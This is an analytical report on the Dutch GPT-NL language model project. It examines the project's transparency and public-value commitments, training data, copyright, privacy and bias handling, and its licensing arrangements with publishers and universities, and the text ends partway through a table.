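# GPT-NL's commitments to transparency, public values and responsible AI

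## What GPT-NL is and what its makers promised

GPT-NL is a Dutch-English language model that three Dutch organisations have developed with public money: the research organisation TNO, the IT cooperative SURF and the Netherlands Forensic Institute (NFI). A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, which enables it to write, summarise and answer questions. According to TNO's *GPT-NL*, the project's own page, the Netherlands Enterprise Agency (RVO) funds the work with €13.5 million on behalf of the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Climate Policy. The makers offer GPT-NL as an alternative to the models of large American and Chinese companies, which disclose little about the text they train on. They have also made public promises about how they would build and run it.

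Some technical terms recur in those promises. Developers first put a model through pre-training, the largest stage, in which it learns from raw text measured in tokens, each a word or part of a word. This produces weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, and whoever has them can run the model and adapt it. A much shorter stage, fine-tuning, then teaches the model to follow instructions. According to project slides from March 2026, GPT-NL (2026), pre-training used about 540 billion tokens. The model went through them three times on 88 specialised chips, and each pass took roughly a month and a half. Fine-tuning used about 170 million tokens and took some twelve hours. The three pre-training passes add up to about 1.6 trillion tokens, which explains why TNO's *GPT-NL*, a separate page for prospective customers, gives a figure of more than 1 trillion.

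### Partners and dates

*GPT-NL* (2024), a workshop paper by two TNO researchers, Barbereau and Dom, describes how the partners divide the work. TNO, the national organisation for applied research, brings experience with privacy and anonymisation, and staff who study bias and social harm in AI. SURF, which belongs to Dutch universities and other educational and research institutions, provides the national supercomputer, Snellius, and the people who know how to train models on it. The NFI provides a first use for GPT-NL. Its experts face terabytes of evidence, more than anyone could read in time, and it already uses AI models to sort them. According to TNO's second progress report on the project, *De ontwikkeling van GPT-NL* (2026), the NFI tests GPT-NL by fine-tuning it on forensic data and comparing it with the NFI's current models. The whole team has about 25 people.

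The partners submitted their plan, "Facility for a sovereign Dutch language model", in May 2023, and TNO announced the project on 2 November that year. (Barbereau and Dom date the award to the end of November.) In Computer Weekly's *Netherlands starts building its own AI language model*, the AI expert Remy Gieling hoped the €13.5 million budget would be enough, but was "healthily skeptical", given the billions that Microsoft and Google were investing.

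The announcement set aside the first year for building the model, and Lensink's early presentation, *De waarde van een Nederlands taalmodel*, scheduled training from October 2024 to the second quarter of 2025. Training began late, in June 2025, about when it was due to end. By February 2026 pre-training was complete and five organisations were starting trials of a beta version, with a wider release planned for the second half of the year. The five included TNO and the NFI themselves, so the first round of testing was partly in-house.

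The government has meanwhile become more closely involved in the project. Digital Government's *GPT-NL preparing for next phase* (2026), an official news item from April, reports that the Interior Ministry is leading the current phase and that the national digitalisation strategy names GPT-NL. It also states that owners had given explicit permission for all the training data. TNO makes a more modest claim, since its customer page also lists data under permissive licences, which allow reuse without asking, and synthetic data, which is computer-generated text.

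### From "completely public" to four values

TNO's *The Netherlands starts realisation GPT-NL, its own open AI-language model* (2023) promised a step towards "transparent, fair and verifiable use of AI", with respect for the ownership of data. It also described a facility open to partners who wanted to contribute data or build applications. It called the model "open" but did not define the term. To many developers, an open model is one whose weights anyone can download, and stricter ones expect the training data to be available too. Selmar Smit, the project's founder, went furthest, saying in an interview that Computer Weekly quoted that "the source data and the algorithm will be completely public." He said anyone would be able to search the data and object to the use of particular material.

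The project dropped that version within a year. In its September 2024 slides for a data trade fair, it wrote of "striving to be as transparent and compliant as possible" (GPT-NL, 2024). The same month, Barbereau and Dom ruled out publishing the datasets at all, because some personal or sensitive information might remain in them. The team eventually published the freely reusable part of the training text in full (van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026, *GPT-NL Public Corpus*), but only descriptions of the part that rights holders licensed to it.

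TNO now groups its promises under four values, each with undertakings of its own.

| Value | What TNO undertakes |
|---|---|
| Sovereign | Develop the model in the Netherlands and Europe; keep full control over model, data and choices; avoid dependence on non-European providers |
| Open and transparent | Document choices about data and training, and the handling of bias and ethical risks; publish the source code; share detailed insight into the dataset; supply the weights under a controlled licence |
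| Trustworthy | Train from scratch; safeguard intellectual property; remove or anonymise personal data before training; exclude confidential and harmful content; avoid duplicates |
| Reciprocal | Involve data providers in development; give them a voice through the Content Board; return part of the revenue to creators |

Some of these commitments are easier to hold TNO to than others. Anyone can check whether the source code is online, but "full control", under the first value, is harder to define. It is also too strong a description of the whole chain, because the chips in the March 2026 slides are H100s, which the American company Nvidia designs. Sovereignty here means that Dutch public organisations own the model and make decisions about it. When asked whether GPT-NL might one day end up in American hands, product manager Saskia Lensink answered in the progress report that TNO would never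 become American.

GPT-NL's commitment to being trustworthy rests on the choice to train the model from scratch. Many smaller developers train an existing model further, which is far cheaper, but they then inherit whatever that model learned from, including pirated books or private data. Training from scratch avoids this, but it makes the promise depend entirely on how well the team filtered its own data.

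The 2024 slides give a more practical "minimal set of commitments" for responsible development. The team would communicate at regular intervals, publish a document explaining how it decides about datasets, define success in both technical and social terms, and announce consultations with fixed time windows. It would include ethical dilemmas in its regular reports, publish all code, and provide dataset and model cards, which are standardised descriptions of what went into a dataset or model and what it is suited for. It would also review the commitments from time to time. Most of them require a document or event that an outsider could look for, so the list is a better test of the project than the four values.

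### Five requirements for public interest AI

Two EU laws underlie much of what the makers promise. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, governs any use of information about identifiable people. Organisations need a legal ground to use such data, may use no more than their purpose requires, and must respect people's rights to see, correct and sometimes erase data about them. If the risk to privacy is significant, organisations must first assess it in writing, as the Netherlands Enterprise Agency explains in *Performing a data protection impact assessment (DPIA)*.

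The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. It has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. Since August 2025, providers of new general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

Barbereau and Dom examined whether GPT-NL would serve the public interest as well as obey the law. They checked the project's plans against five requirements from a 2023 article by Theresa Züger and Hadi Asghari, who had derived them from political theory. They disclose that they are directly or indirectly involved in GPT-NL and aware of their own confirmation bias. They also wrote the paper while the team was still collecting data, so it is best read as a careful statement of intentions.

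The case for GPT-NL begins with its public, non-profit purpose. The paper starts from a Dutch government position that public organisations could not use American or Chinese models, since nobody could guarantee that these complied with Dutch and European law. A compliant Dutch model would remove that obstacle and reduce dependence on foreign suppliers. Practice has since weakened the premise. According to the second progress report, TNO's internal rule for generative AI is "Copilot, tenzij" ("Copilot, unless"), which makes Microsoft's assistant the default and GPT-NL a candidate for the confidential work that falls under the "unless". The same report describes an Interior Ministry assistant that already runs on a commercial model. Legal compliance was still a target in 2024. TNO's customer page now presents it as a fact, without naming a regulator or auditor who has confirmed it. Outsiders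 can check only parts of the claim against published data and documents.

On equality, the paper promises access for everyone at a non-profit fee that covers running costs and reinvestment. A price list and annual accounts would be enough to verify this. In February 2026, however, the model's cost was still among the questions the team heard most often, and the customer page describes GPT-NL as "specifically for professional and enterprise use", which is narrower than everyone. The authors also expected to avoid bias because the data would represent Dutch society, but only tests of the data and the model could confirm this.

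The evidence for participation is thinner. Barbereau and Dom point to the consortium, whose members would act as checks and balances on one another, and to the voluntary supply of data, which the project would support with cleaning and anonymisation tools. But the three partners share an interest in the project's success, and supplying data is mostly open to organisations that have a lot of it. Citizens who appear in the texts, or who will receive letters the model helped to write, have no obvious way to take part in either arrangement. The consultations on the 2024 list of commitments could have given them one.

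The paper promised "the highest technical standards" for technical safeguards but said the project could not yet disclose which ones, so nobody could have checked the promise in 2024. Much more can be checked now. *Data Curation Pipeline* (de Oliveira Filho, Roncea and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that cleans and selects the text in 95 pages, and *Training Pipeline* (de Oliveira Filho, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) describes the training system in 109. TNO classifies both documents as public. There is less evidence on performance. The progress report says GPT-NL does better than older models such as "ChatGPT-3" on some tasks, including summarising, and mentions the public benchmark EuroEval, but it gives no scores.

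The paper is most specific about the last requirement, openness to validation, which bears on all the others. The project would publish data sheets, which describe a dataset without revealing its contents, instead of the datasets themselves. The GPT-NL team has done something close to this on Hugging Face, where it describes the collections in its training text, including the licensed ones. An entry records the material's source, usage rights and age, and whether it may contain personal information or offensive language. The entries vary in quality. In the sample entry, for the Dutch Language Institute, several answers read "onduidelijk" (unclear) and the statistics field is empty. The team notes that it is still gathering information for some collections.

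Privacy First's *GPT-NL* (2026), an article by the foundation behind the Dutch Privacy Awards, reports that the project carried out a data protection impact assessment for the entire system and published it. The assessment would allow a closer check on privacy, but the article does not link to it and largely relays the team's own account.

Barbereau and Dom also relate their five requirements to the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, which an expert group wrote for the European Commission in 2019. The guidelines start with principles based on fundamental rights, then set out key requirements such as transparency and human oversight, and end with a list of questions for assessing a system. They assume legal compliance and deal with ethics and robustness. GPT-NL's makers say they formally build the model in line with the guidelines. The paper doesn't substantiate this claim, because it offers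 only a tentative diagram of the overlap between the five requirements and the guidelines and doesn't explain how the team puts each requirement into practice.

### Quarterly reports and the Algorithm Register

According to Barbereau and Dom, the project had published a list of commitments and aimed to report on them every quarter. The trade-fair slides of the same month say "at regular intervals", which is easier to achieve. The project's main public output since training began has been as follows:

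- July 2025: a news item on the agreement with newspaper publishers, TNO's *Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL* (2025).
- November and December 2025: the two technical documents by de Oliveira Filho and colleagues.
- 26 February 2026: the second numbered progress report, with a revised version on 18 March.
- April 2026: the paper on the public corpus by van Oort and colleagues.
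- June and July 2026: profiles of two team members, beginning with TNO's *Time setter story* (2026) on Jesse van Oort, who leads the data collection.
- 10 November 2026: an article on a newsroom trial at the publisher DPG Media.

This is a respectable amount of material, and the technical documents go deeper than a quarterly bulletin would, but the reports have not appeared quarterly. By February 2026, nine quarters after the launch, there were two numbered reports. The second opens with an interview about "the second year of GPT-NL", which suggests an annual rhythm, and TNO's project page still linked to that interview in November 2026. The report consists of interviews, descriptions of the trials, answers to common questions and a history of the data collection, and does not go through the commitments one by one. The history is candid in places. The team admits, for instance, that its original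 plan to let data providers leave at any moment proved unrealistic.

The remaining promise concerns the Algorithm Register, a public website where Dutch government organisations describe the algorithms they use, with a focus on those that have a large impact on people. Barbereau and Dom wrote that public bodies would list the tools they built with GPT-NL, and would add GPT-NL itself as soon as it came into use in the Netherlands. They expected registration to become a legal obligation by the end of 2024. The register opened on 21 December 2022. Parliament had asked for it and for a duty to use it, according to the Interior Ministry's letter *Stand van zaken Algoritmeregister* (Ministerie van BZK, 2022). By April 2026 it held 1,421 descriptions, according to the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026).

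TNO cannot keep this promise alone, because the organisations that use the model have to make the entries. The second progress report describes trials with several public bodies but mentions no entry, and a web search brings up none for GPT-NL. This is weak evidence, because an entry might give only the name of the tool, such as Gem, a chatbot used by nearly thirty municipalities and included in the first trials. A ministry could also argue that a feasibility study does not yet count as use.

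## The public training data: copyright, personal data and bias

The GPT-NL Public Corpus is the part of the training text that anyone may download, so it is the best evidence outsiders have of how the project handles data. Van Oort and colleagues count about 36 billion tokens of Dutch, 207 billion of English, 232 billion of computer code and 48 billion of German and Danish. They included code because earlier research suggests that it improves a model's reasoning, and German and Danish because text in related languages helps when text in the target language is scarce. The whole corpus carries a CC BY licence, so others may reuse it, even commercially, if they give credit. Another 25 billion or so Dutch tokens, which news publishers and other partners licensed to the project, stay private.

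This is a lot of text for Dutch. Common Corpus, a large international collection of freely reusable material, holds about 2 trillion tokens, but only some 8 billion are Dutch, and most of those come from texts about 140 years old. Lensink (2024) had presented GPT-NL as half Dutch and half English, but even with the private text included, Dutch makes up only about 61 billion of the roughly 540 billion training tokens, or 11%. The team repeated some collections more than others during training, so the actual proportions may differ.

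Publishing the corpus reversed the position of 2024, when Barbereau and Dom cited privacy as the reason not to release any datasets. Van Oort and colleagues acknowledge that the privacy risk remains, but they don't explain the change. A likely reason is that most of the Dutch text, such as council papers and court rulings, was already public, so a cleaned copy exposes little that was not already online. Publication does make mistakes harder to undo, because nobody can recall the copies that others have downloaded, even if a council removes the original document from its website.

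### Why Wikipedia is missing

The team's copyright rule starts from the unsettled legal question of whether a trained model is a "derivative work", an adapted version of the texts it learned from. It might be, because training transforms the texts into weights and models sometimes memorise passages. Van Oort and colleagues therefore assume that it could be, and work out what that would mean for Creative Commons licences, the standard terms under which many authors share their work.

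Some of these licences forbid adapted versions ("no derivatives"), which rules the text out. Others allow adaptations only under the same licence ("share-alike"). A model trained on share-alike text might have to be released under those terms, which the team does not want for a model it intends to license commercially. The team also excludes text licensed only for non-commercial use, whatever the courts decide about derivative works, because the corpus has to serve commercial models. That leaves CC BY, CC0 (by which authors give up their rights) and works in the public domain. For code, the team accepts only four common types of open-source licence: Apache 2.0, MIT, BSD and Unlicense.

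GPT-NL excludes Wikipedia as a precaution because of its share-alike licence. This is a real loss for the model, because the corpus has little recent information about the world, as its developers acknowledge. Common Corpus does include Wikipedia. The exclusion will prove unnecessary if courts decide that models are not derivative works, but if they decide the opposite, GPT-NL will have avoided a problem that many other developers will face.

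EU law has a text and data mining exception that lets developers analyse publicly accessible works unless the owner has opted out in a machine-readable way. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use, respects opt-outs in robots.txt, the file in which a website tells crawlers what to leave alone. But owners may also opt out in other machine-readable ways, and van Oort and colleagues know of no tool that finds them all with an acceptable error rate, so they decided to take only web pages that carry a permissive licence.

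Finding such pages is harder than it sounds. A search for links to Creative Commons also catches articles about copyright, and pages where the licence covers only the icons. Together with the Dutch Language Institute and the university KU Leuven, the team built a tool that reads the full structure of each page, and records where the licence appears and whether several licences conflict. In seven Common Crawl snapshots it found 2.8 million Dutch documents with 2.76 billion tokens. For GPT-NL the team then filtered these much more strictly:

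1. It grouped the pages by website and dropped sites without a suitable licence.
2. It kept only pages with the licence in the header or footer, where it usually covers the whole site.
3. It checked the largest sites by hand, those with more than 250,000 words, and kept only the ones it had verified.

About 1.5% of the tokens remained, or 37 million words. Part of the loss is harmless, since the larger set contains duplicates. But the last step also discards small websites with valid licences because nobody had time to check them. The team wanted to exclude every wrongly licensed page and accepted getting almost no data from the web.

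### How the team cleans and rates the text

For each collection, the team first gathers background information, often by talking to the people who made the collection. It then takes a representative sample, puts it into a uniform format, detects the language and applies simple quality filters, such as a minimum length or a limit on duplicate lines. The software scores the sample on five languages and eleven quality measures.

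Next, people read examples from different score ranges, especially those close to the cut-off, which show the worst text that would still get through. The reviewers can adjust the filters for each collection. For example, a standard language filter may score a dialect as "less Dutch" and discard it, so the team can lower the cut-off for that collection. The team then applies the adjusted filters to the entire collection, removes personal data and harmful language, and deletes duplicates.

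In the last step, the team analyses whether harmful language, leftover personal information or poor quality could damage a model, and may still reject the collection. Developers commonly repeat some material during training. If the team accepts the collection, it considers the risk level when deciding how often to repeat the text, and generally repeats risky collections less. The team rates the risks using its own judgement, but publishes the ratings with the corpus, so other developers can make different choices.

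The team removed duplicates within collections but not between them, so the same text may appear several times across council documents, government announcements and Woogle (a collection of open government documents). The corpus therefore holds somewhat less than 36 billion tokens of unique Dutch text, and official documents are overrepresented.

The pipeline includes an external tool, PrivateAI, for handling personal data. According to de Oliveira Filho and colleagues, the pipeline anonymises or removes information that identifies people who are not public figures. The team told Privacy First that it removes e-mail addresses and phone numbers because a model learns little from them, and that it built special filters for public figures. Some of the team's filters were too strict and removed material by mistake.

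Van Oort and colleagues report one check of how well the software replaces personal data, in which people reviewed 100 documents by hand. They found some false alarms, where the software had replaced something that was not personal, but no personal data that it had missed.

That is encouraging, but 100 documents is a very small sample. If 3% of all documents still contained personal data the software should have replaced, the chance of finding none in 100 random documents would be about 5% (0.97^100). So the check is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with misses in up to about 3% of documents. For the more than 750,000 court rulings alone, that would be over 22,000 documents. The real figure may be far lower. Checking 3,000 documents and finding no misses would have lowered the upper limit to about 0.1%, which seems a reasonable amount of work for a model promoted for its privacy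 protection.

The calculation also assumes that the team chose the documents at random and that the reviewers overlooked nothing. Van Oort and colleagues don't describe how they drew the sample, but they warn that some personal information may remain. Van Oort said in TNO's profile of him that "you never get data that comes out completely clean".

### Whose Dutch the model learned

Barbereau and Dom expected the donated data to represent Dutch society and thereby prevent bias. The table groups the Dutch part of the public corpus by origin, using token counts from van Oort and colleagues.

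| Origin of the Dutch text | Tokens (billions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Municipal and provincial councils | 14.1 | 39% |
| National government documents, parliament and courts | 9.0 | 25% |
| Synthetic text | 7.5 | 21% |
| National library and archives | 4.1 | 11% |
| Belgian and EU documents | 1.4 | 4% |
| Other, including schools, science and the web | 0.3 | 1% |

Councils, government, parliament and courts supply about 63% of the public Dutch tokens. Adding the private Dutch text lowers their share to roughly 38%, but much of that private text is journalism, which is also professional writing. Informal writing by ordinary people is almost absent. Teaching materials for schools come to 30 million tokens, less than 0.1%.

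The project had good reasons to avoid social media, where abuse is common, but experts described the drawbacks to the team at two meetings in Utrecht in September 2024. Baten, Blok and colleagues (2025), all from the project's partners, report on these meetings. The team had invited 24 people and seven came, from universities, research institutes and a consultancy. They warned that a dataset without social media could distort the range of Dutch opinion, and that a model trained without street slang may misinterpret the people who use it. They also distinguished between texts *about* a minority, which are plentiful in official documents, and texts *by* its members.

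The experts did not agree on what good representation would be. They advised the team to describe the Netherlands as it is now, not as it might become or ought to be. Even that is difficult, because Dutch-language texts mostly reflect the norms of Dutch-speaking society, so residents with another language, culture or religion may recognise less of themselves in the model. The experts knew of no established way to measure such gaps in a body of text and suggested starting with simple techniques, such as counting which words appear near a group's name. Above all, they asked the team to be open about what was missing.

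The team approached organisations for data from and about minorities, but according to Baten and colleagues, many of them did not own the rights to their publications or had too little text. For the first version, the project set a minimum of 10 million words per dataset, because it needed at least 300 billion tokens and could not process every small collection. The rule is understandable, but it disadvantages small communities almost by design. The team doesn't seem to have applied it strictly, since the corpus includes a collection of about 5 million tokens from the government's audit service, although that collection may have been larger before cleaning. A later survey, meant to gather varied examples for fine-tuning, also failed to reach a diverse group.

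Baten and colleagues conclude that GPT-NL, too, will be biased. This is a retreat from the expectation of 2024, and Lieke Dom co-wrote both documents.

The team planned somewhat better coverage of regional languages. Besides adjusting for dialects, it set out to collect text in Frisian, the second language of the Netherlands, and its software scores Frisian separately. But the published overview gives no total for Frisian, so the paper doesn't show how much of it the model was trained on.

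The texts in the archives are at least 100 years old, and van Oort and colleagues acknowledge that they contain "a lot of harmful content". The team kept them for what they show about Dutch history and culture, and recommends that others inspect them before use. The Utrecht experts had suggested that heritage collections could be exempt from such filtering, because removing all antisemitic writing might also remove what a model needs to explain the Holocaust. This is a sensible argument for keeping the archives, but it leaves open whether the model has learned to describe old prejudices or to repeat them.

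Only tests of the finished model can answer this. Baten and colleagues announced that the project would develop its own bias benchmark, evaluate the model with stakeholders and publish the results. As of early December 2026, no bias test of GPT-NL appears to be public. The performance tests named in TNO's February 2026 progress report do not cover bias.

The team could build on existing Dutch tests for bias. *Dutch CrowS-Pairs* (2025) adapts an existing test for stereotypes to Dutch, and *WinoQueer-NL* (2026) measures prejudice against LGBTQ+ people, including stereotypes added specifically for Dutch. *A Dutch Benchmark to Assess Social Bias in LLMs* (2026) has models make hiring decisions about applicants whose background is either described or suggested only by a first name. All four models tested, including the Dutch GEITje and the European EuroLLM, showed some bias. The test is freely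 available on the GitHub page of the Interior Ministry, which is trying out GPT-NL for a digital assistant.

### Dutch text from other models

About a fifth of the Dutch tokens in the public corpus are synthetic. Most of these, 6.2 billion, come from English and Spanish YouTube transcripts that the team translated with MADLAD-400, an open translation model from Google. The transcripts add spoken language and many speakers, which the corpus badly needs. But Barbereau and Dom had criticised models like ChatGPT because most of their Dutch was translated and therefore lacked cultural and linguistic subtleties. The same objection applies to the translated transcripts, which make up 17% of GPT-NL's public Dutch text.

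The other 1.3 billion tokens are a substitute for Wikipedia and come from its sister project Wikidata, which stores facts as short records under a CC0 licence. The team wrote scripts that turned the records into Dutch sentences, then had Microsoft's model Phi-4 rephrase them because they sounded repetitive. It removed trivial facts and people without a Wikipedia page. Van Oort and colleagues admit that the result still reads less well than human writing. The sentences can also be false if they leave out a record's dates. The team's own example gives Willem-Alexander the title Prince of Orange, which he held until he became king in 2013.

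Using text generated by Phi-4 is in tension with the promise to train from scratch on data of known origin. Nobody outside Microsoft can fully trace what Phi-4 was trained on, and some of that material may appear in its output. The team's own copyright rule adds to the concern, because if a model may be a derivative work of its training data, text generated by that model may also contain traces of the data.

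Van Oort and colleagues reject synthetic text that a model writes from its own knowledge, such as an encyclopedia paragraph, because nobody can trace the facts. They accept translations and rewritten records, where all the main information comes from a lawful source. They consider the risk of "leakage" from the other model limited.

This answer is good on accuracy but weaker on copyright, because copyright protects wording more than facts, and the other models supplied the wording. In practice the risk looks small. A sentence about someone's title is unlikely to reproduce a passage from a novel, and a translation has to follow its source. Still, "limited risk" is a weaker commitment than complete control over the data. The team also doesn't describe checking the licences of individual YouTube videos in the way it checked those of websites.

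### "The only language model that complies with the GDPR"

This phrase comes from the headline of a February 2026 article by the Dutch technology site Tweakers, which CIO Platform's *Dutch GPT‑NL is ready for use* (2026) summarises. The summary does not attribute the phrase to anyone, but it quotes a similar verdict by the foundation Privacy First, whose Dutch Privacy Awards jury had called GPT-NL the *first* language model worldwide that demonstrably complies with the law. "Only" is a stronger claim, because it implies that no other model does. The project had already encouraged this kind of language in July 2025, while the model was still in training, when Vels (2025), in *Founder GPT-NL*, interviewed Selmar Smit under the headline "First legal-compliant language model".

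The jury consisted of eight privacy specialists, including data protection officers, a lawyer and a computer scientist. Privacy First's *Nederlandse Privacy Awards 2026 Juryrapport* (2026) states that they selected from the entries, held a round of pitches and watched video presentations. They considered social impact, innovation and viability, and for the winners also discussed privacy by design. The report mentions no technical examination of the model or its data. GPT-NL won the award for raising awareness, while the technology award went to a hospital project that analyses encrypted data on child abuse.

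On 28 January 2026, the jury also praised GPT-NL's complete transparency about its sources and called its openness unique among language models. The public corpus was not yet out, and according to TNO's progress report, staff were still preparing it a month later. The openness was also not unique. Van Oort and colleagues themselves cite Dolma, an open training corpus of three trillion tokens from 2024. In Europe, the OpenEuroLLM consortium has now released a model with its weights, training code, logs and much of its training data, according to WATTBA's *Europees open AI-model Prelude laat iedereen zien hoe het is gemaakt* (2026).

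None of this means that GPT-NL breaks the GDPR, which doesn't require a dataset to be free of personal data. The team has also visibly tried to use no more than it needs. But a publisher's permission covers only the copyright in an article. It doesn't give the project a legal ground for using information about the people in it, so the project needs separate evidence that it complies with privacy law. A hand check of 100 documents and an award are weak evidence for a claim of *demonstrable* compliance.

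A regulator's ruling would carry more weight, but none appears to be public. The Dutch data protection authority has so far addressed the subject in general terms. It consulted on the conditions for lawful models in Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *GDPR preconditions for generative AI* (2025). In Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Verantwoord vooruit* (2026), it concluded that developers can build and use generative AI lawfully, pointed to difficulties and the need for technical safeguards, and announced a legal analysis for later in the year. The GPT-NL team told Privacy First that the authority has used the project as an example in discussions, and that its French counterpart, CNIL, adapted its guidance in light of the project's experience. Both would be signs of serious interest, but would not amount to approval of the model.

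## Permission from news publishers and universities

Most of GPT-NL's public data was already free to reuse because it was in the public domain or carried a permissive licence. For recent, well-written Dutch, the team had to ask the country's commercial news publishers and university libraries for permission. The publishers agreed in July 2025. The libraries at first raised no objection to the use of openly licensed articles, but their own copyright specialists then advised them to reverse that position for all articles except those in the public domain. Both groups liked the project, but unlike the publishers, who could license their archives, the universities mostly held copies of texts that belonged to other people.

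### The agreement with NDP Nieuwsmedia

NDP Nieuwsmedia is the trade association of Dutch commercial news publishers, such as DPG Media, Mediahuis, Erdee Mediagroep and De Groene Amsterdammer. TNO announced that the association's members would supply a substantial part of the archives of more than 30 national and regional titles, and that the news agency ANP would join them. In slides from March 2026, TNO described the material as 25 years of newspaper articles. TNO put it at over 20 billion tokens, so news makes up most of the roughly 25 billion Dutch tokens that partners licensed to the project. Earlier data contributors included the Dutch central bank, the legal consultancy ICTRecht and the Utrecht Archives.

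TNO calls this the first time anywhere that private news publishers have worked collectively with an AI developer. TNO originally announced an agreement with the "vast majority" of publishers, but in its second progress report it wrote "all".

The publishers had their own reasons to take part. Stefan Heijdendael, who advises NDP on AI, told Vels that its members spend €400 million a year on journalists' salaries, while AI companies scrape their archives without permission or payment. He feared that products built on journalists' work would outcompete journalism. An agreement with GPT-NL would show that a developer could ask publishers for permission before using their work.

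The publishers also worried about what would happen to their articles inside a model. Language models sometimes memorise passages, especially ones that recur in the training data, and a user may be able to extract an article by typing its opening words and letting the model continue. TNO announced "strict agreements" to prevent this and later said the team had built in extra measures, but it named none of them in either text. Removing duplicates, which the team does within each collection, should help. A filter could also compare answers with the archive and block matches, but it would sit outside the weights, and customers can run GPT-NL on their own servers, where TNO cannot see the output. In those cases, the publishers have to rely on how TNO trained the model and on the customer's contract. TNO could provide better evidence than either with an extraction test, by feeding the model the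 openings of several thousand licensed articles and publishing how often it completes them word for word.

### Half of the licence revenue

The publishers receive no money in advance. Buying licences for the data would have cost millions that the project did not have, according to its September 2025 slides in Marketing OGZ's *GPT-NL-bouwen aan een soeverein en eerlijk taalmodel voor Nederland* (2025). Instead, it promised data owners 50% of the revenue from commercial licences and reserved the other half for continuing GPT-NL. The owners can take their share as money or as access to the model. Access might suit DPG Media, which has been testing GPT-NL in its newsroom.

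Paul Keller's *GPT-NL respects copyright* (Open Future, 2026) cites the project's published Revenue Sharing Mechanism, which gives contributors half of the net licence revenue, meaning what remains after the project deducts some costs. If licences brought in €1 million and the project deducted €600,000, contributors would share €200,000 rather than €500,000. The deductions could be large, because the subsidy conditions require GPT-NL to set charges that recover its running costs, according to Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* (2026).

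Even on a generous reading of the formula, the publishers can expect only modest payments. One per cent of their members' annual salary bill is €4 million. GPT-NL would need at least €8 million a year in net licence revenue to pay them that much, even if no other contributor took a share. The project's total budget so far is €13.5 million.

Keller doubts that the model can earn such sums, and warns that the publishers may end up with "50% of next to nothing". He cites test results that TNO included in a technical document in late 2025. Edwin Rijgersberg, who led the NFI's part of the project until September 2025, compared them with the scores of GPT-3.5, Llama 2 7B and the newer Mistral Small 3.2. At least two of these three models beat GPT-NL on each of four Dutch tests, and GPT-NL did barely better than guessing on factual knowledge.

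Keller then added Apertus, a publicly funded Swiss model. Its developers used text from the open web but removed material whose owners had opted out. The version with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) also beat GPT-NL on all four tests, although GPT-NL has 26 billion. Keller concludes that GPT-NL's insistence on permission is holding the model back.

The comparison doesn't quite establish that. Apertus had a larger and different training corpus, as Keller acknowledges, and the GPT-NL scores predate its fine-tuning. TNO's March 2026 slides also report that GPT-NL summarises better than OLMo2, another open model. Keller also has an alternative to promote, a levy on all commercial models trained on public information, which would reach developers who never sign a contract. Still, the scores are a good reason not to expect much licence income soon, unless customers will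 accept a weaker model to get cleaner data.

It is also uncertain whether the money will reach journalists. The September 2025 slides argue that journalists and other creators should be paid for their work, but the agreement pays the owners of the data, in this case publishers. Keller reports that the Dutch authors' union, the Auteursbond, finds it unclear whether and how journalists will share in the proceeds. *Remuneration for AI Training*, a legal paper on journalists' income from AI, warns that across the EU, media companies with large archives would benefit, while individual journalists might not get an appropriate share. TNO could require such a share in its next contracts. Without that requirement, its promise to return revenue to creators depends on what each publisher arranges with its writers.

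### The Content Board

TNO also offered data providers a place on the Content Board, because it did not want to treat them merely as sellers. According to Computable, the parties settle the licence terms and sign a "content contributor agreement", the provider uploads its data through a secure link, and in a closing conversation it can choose to join the board. Members don't have to contribute copyrighted material. The national library, KB, has been on the board since 2024 and supplied only public-domain text. The association of Dutch municipalities, VNG, also takes part.

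It is less clear what the board can decide, for example whether it could block a change to the revenue split or only comment on it. The KB writes that it has "a say in the development and future of the model". Computable writes that members help think about GPT-NL's future and, in an article about VNG, that the board guards the quality and representativeness of the data. TNO promises providers a voice. None of these descriptions mentions a vote, a veto or any decision that would bind TNO, so the board appears to be advisory. Lokke Moerel, the law professor who advised the project, says in the progress report that people often ask her what role the publishers have in its governance, but she doesn't describe that role.

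TNO states that uniform rules apply to every licence agreement with a provider and that anyone can read them on GPT-NL's website. The Revenue Sharing Mechanism that Keller cites supports this. Uniform rules help small providers, because a local archive has far less bargaining power than DPG Media. TNO has also drawn up governance rules for the Content Board but does not say whether they are public.

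### When a provider wants to leave

At first, the team planned to let providers join and leave whenever they liked. It dropped this plan because it could not keep retraining the model. Each retraining would take four or five months, possibly for a single provider, and TNO would then have to make sure every customer switched to the new version.

TNO did not want providers to feel that they could never leave. It now offers a departing provider either measures to keep its content out of the model's answers or continued payment until a new version comes out. TNO doesn't specify who chooses between them.

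The first option deals with the most visible harm, since GPT-NL should no longer give readers a publisher's article. But the model still benefits from having been trained on that article. A filter can recognise copied sentences fairly reliably, but it will be less reliable with paraphrases or with facts that several other newspapers also reported. The provider would also need a way to check that the measures work on customers' own servers.

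With the second option, the provider keeps its income but has no protection against its content appearing in answers. The payments are a share of revenue, so they may be small. They also end when TNO releases a new version, even if some customers keep using the old one. TNO is exploring a successor to GPT-NL but has not announced a date, so a provider that leaves now cannot know how long its text will stay in use.

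Neither option removes the text from the existing model, as TNO openly acknowledges. Its terms are probably close to what a small project can deliver, but they are much weaker than the right to leave at any time, and a provider should consider them before handing over its data.

### The request to the university libraries

Dutch universities keep online repositories of work by their staff and students. SURF asked the university libraries for all documents in these repositories that have a CC0 or CC BY licence. UKB, the libraries' association, referred the request to its copyright working group, whose two opinions appear together in UKB (2025).

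In the first, dated 27 May 2025, the group set out four scenarios, from reserving all rights to supplying both openly licensed articles and student theses, but left the choice to others. The library directors then said they were positive about GPT-NL and had "no objection" to the use of CC0 and CC BY articles, but could not formally approve it because they did not own the rights. The working group later called this position contradictory, with some reason. A statement of no objection from someone who doesn't own the rights has no legal force, but a developer could easily mistake it for permission.

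The directors next asked under what conditions GPT-NL could use the rest of the repositories. The group's answer of 16 December 2025 was much stricter than the question implied.

| Material | Usual owner of the rights | Texts already online | Future texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's and master's theses | The student | Only with each former student's permission | After a new licence and a working opt-out |
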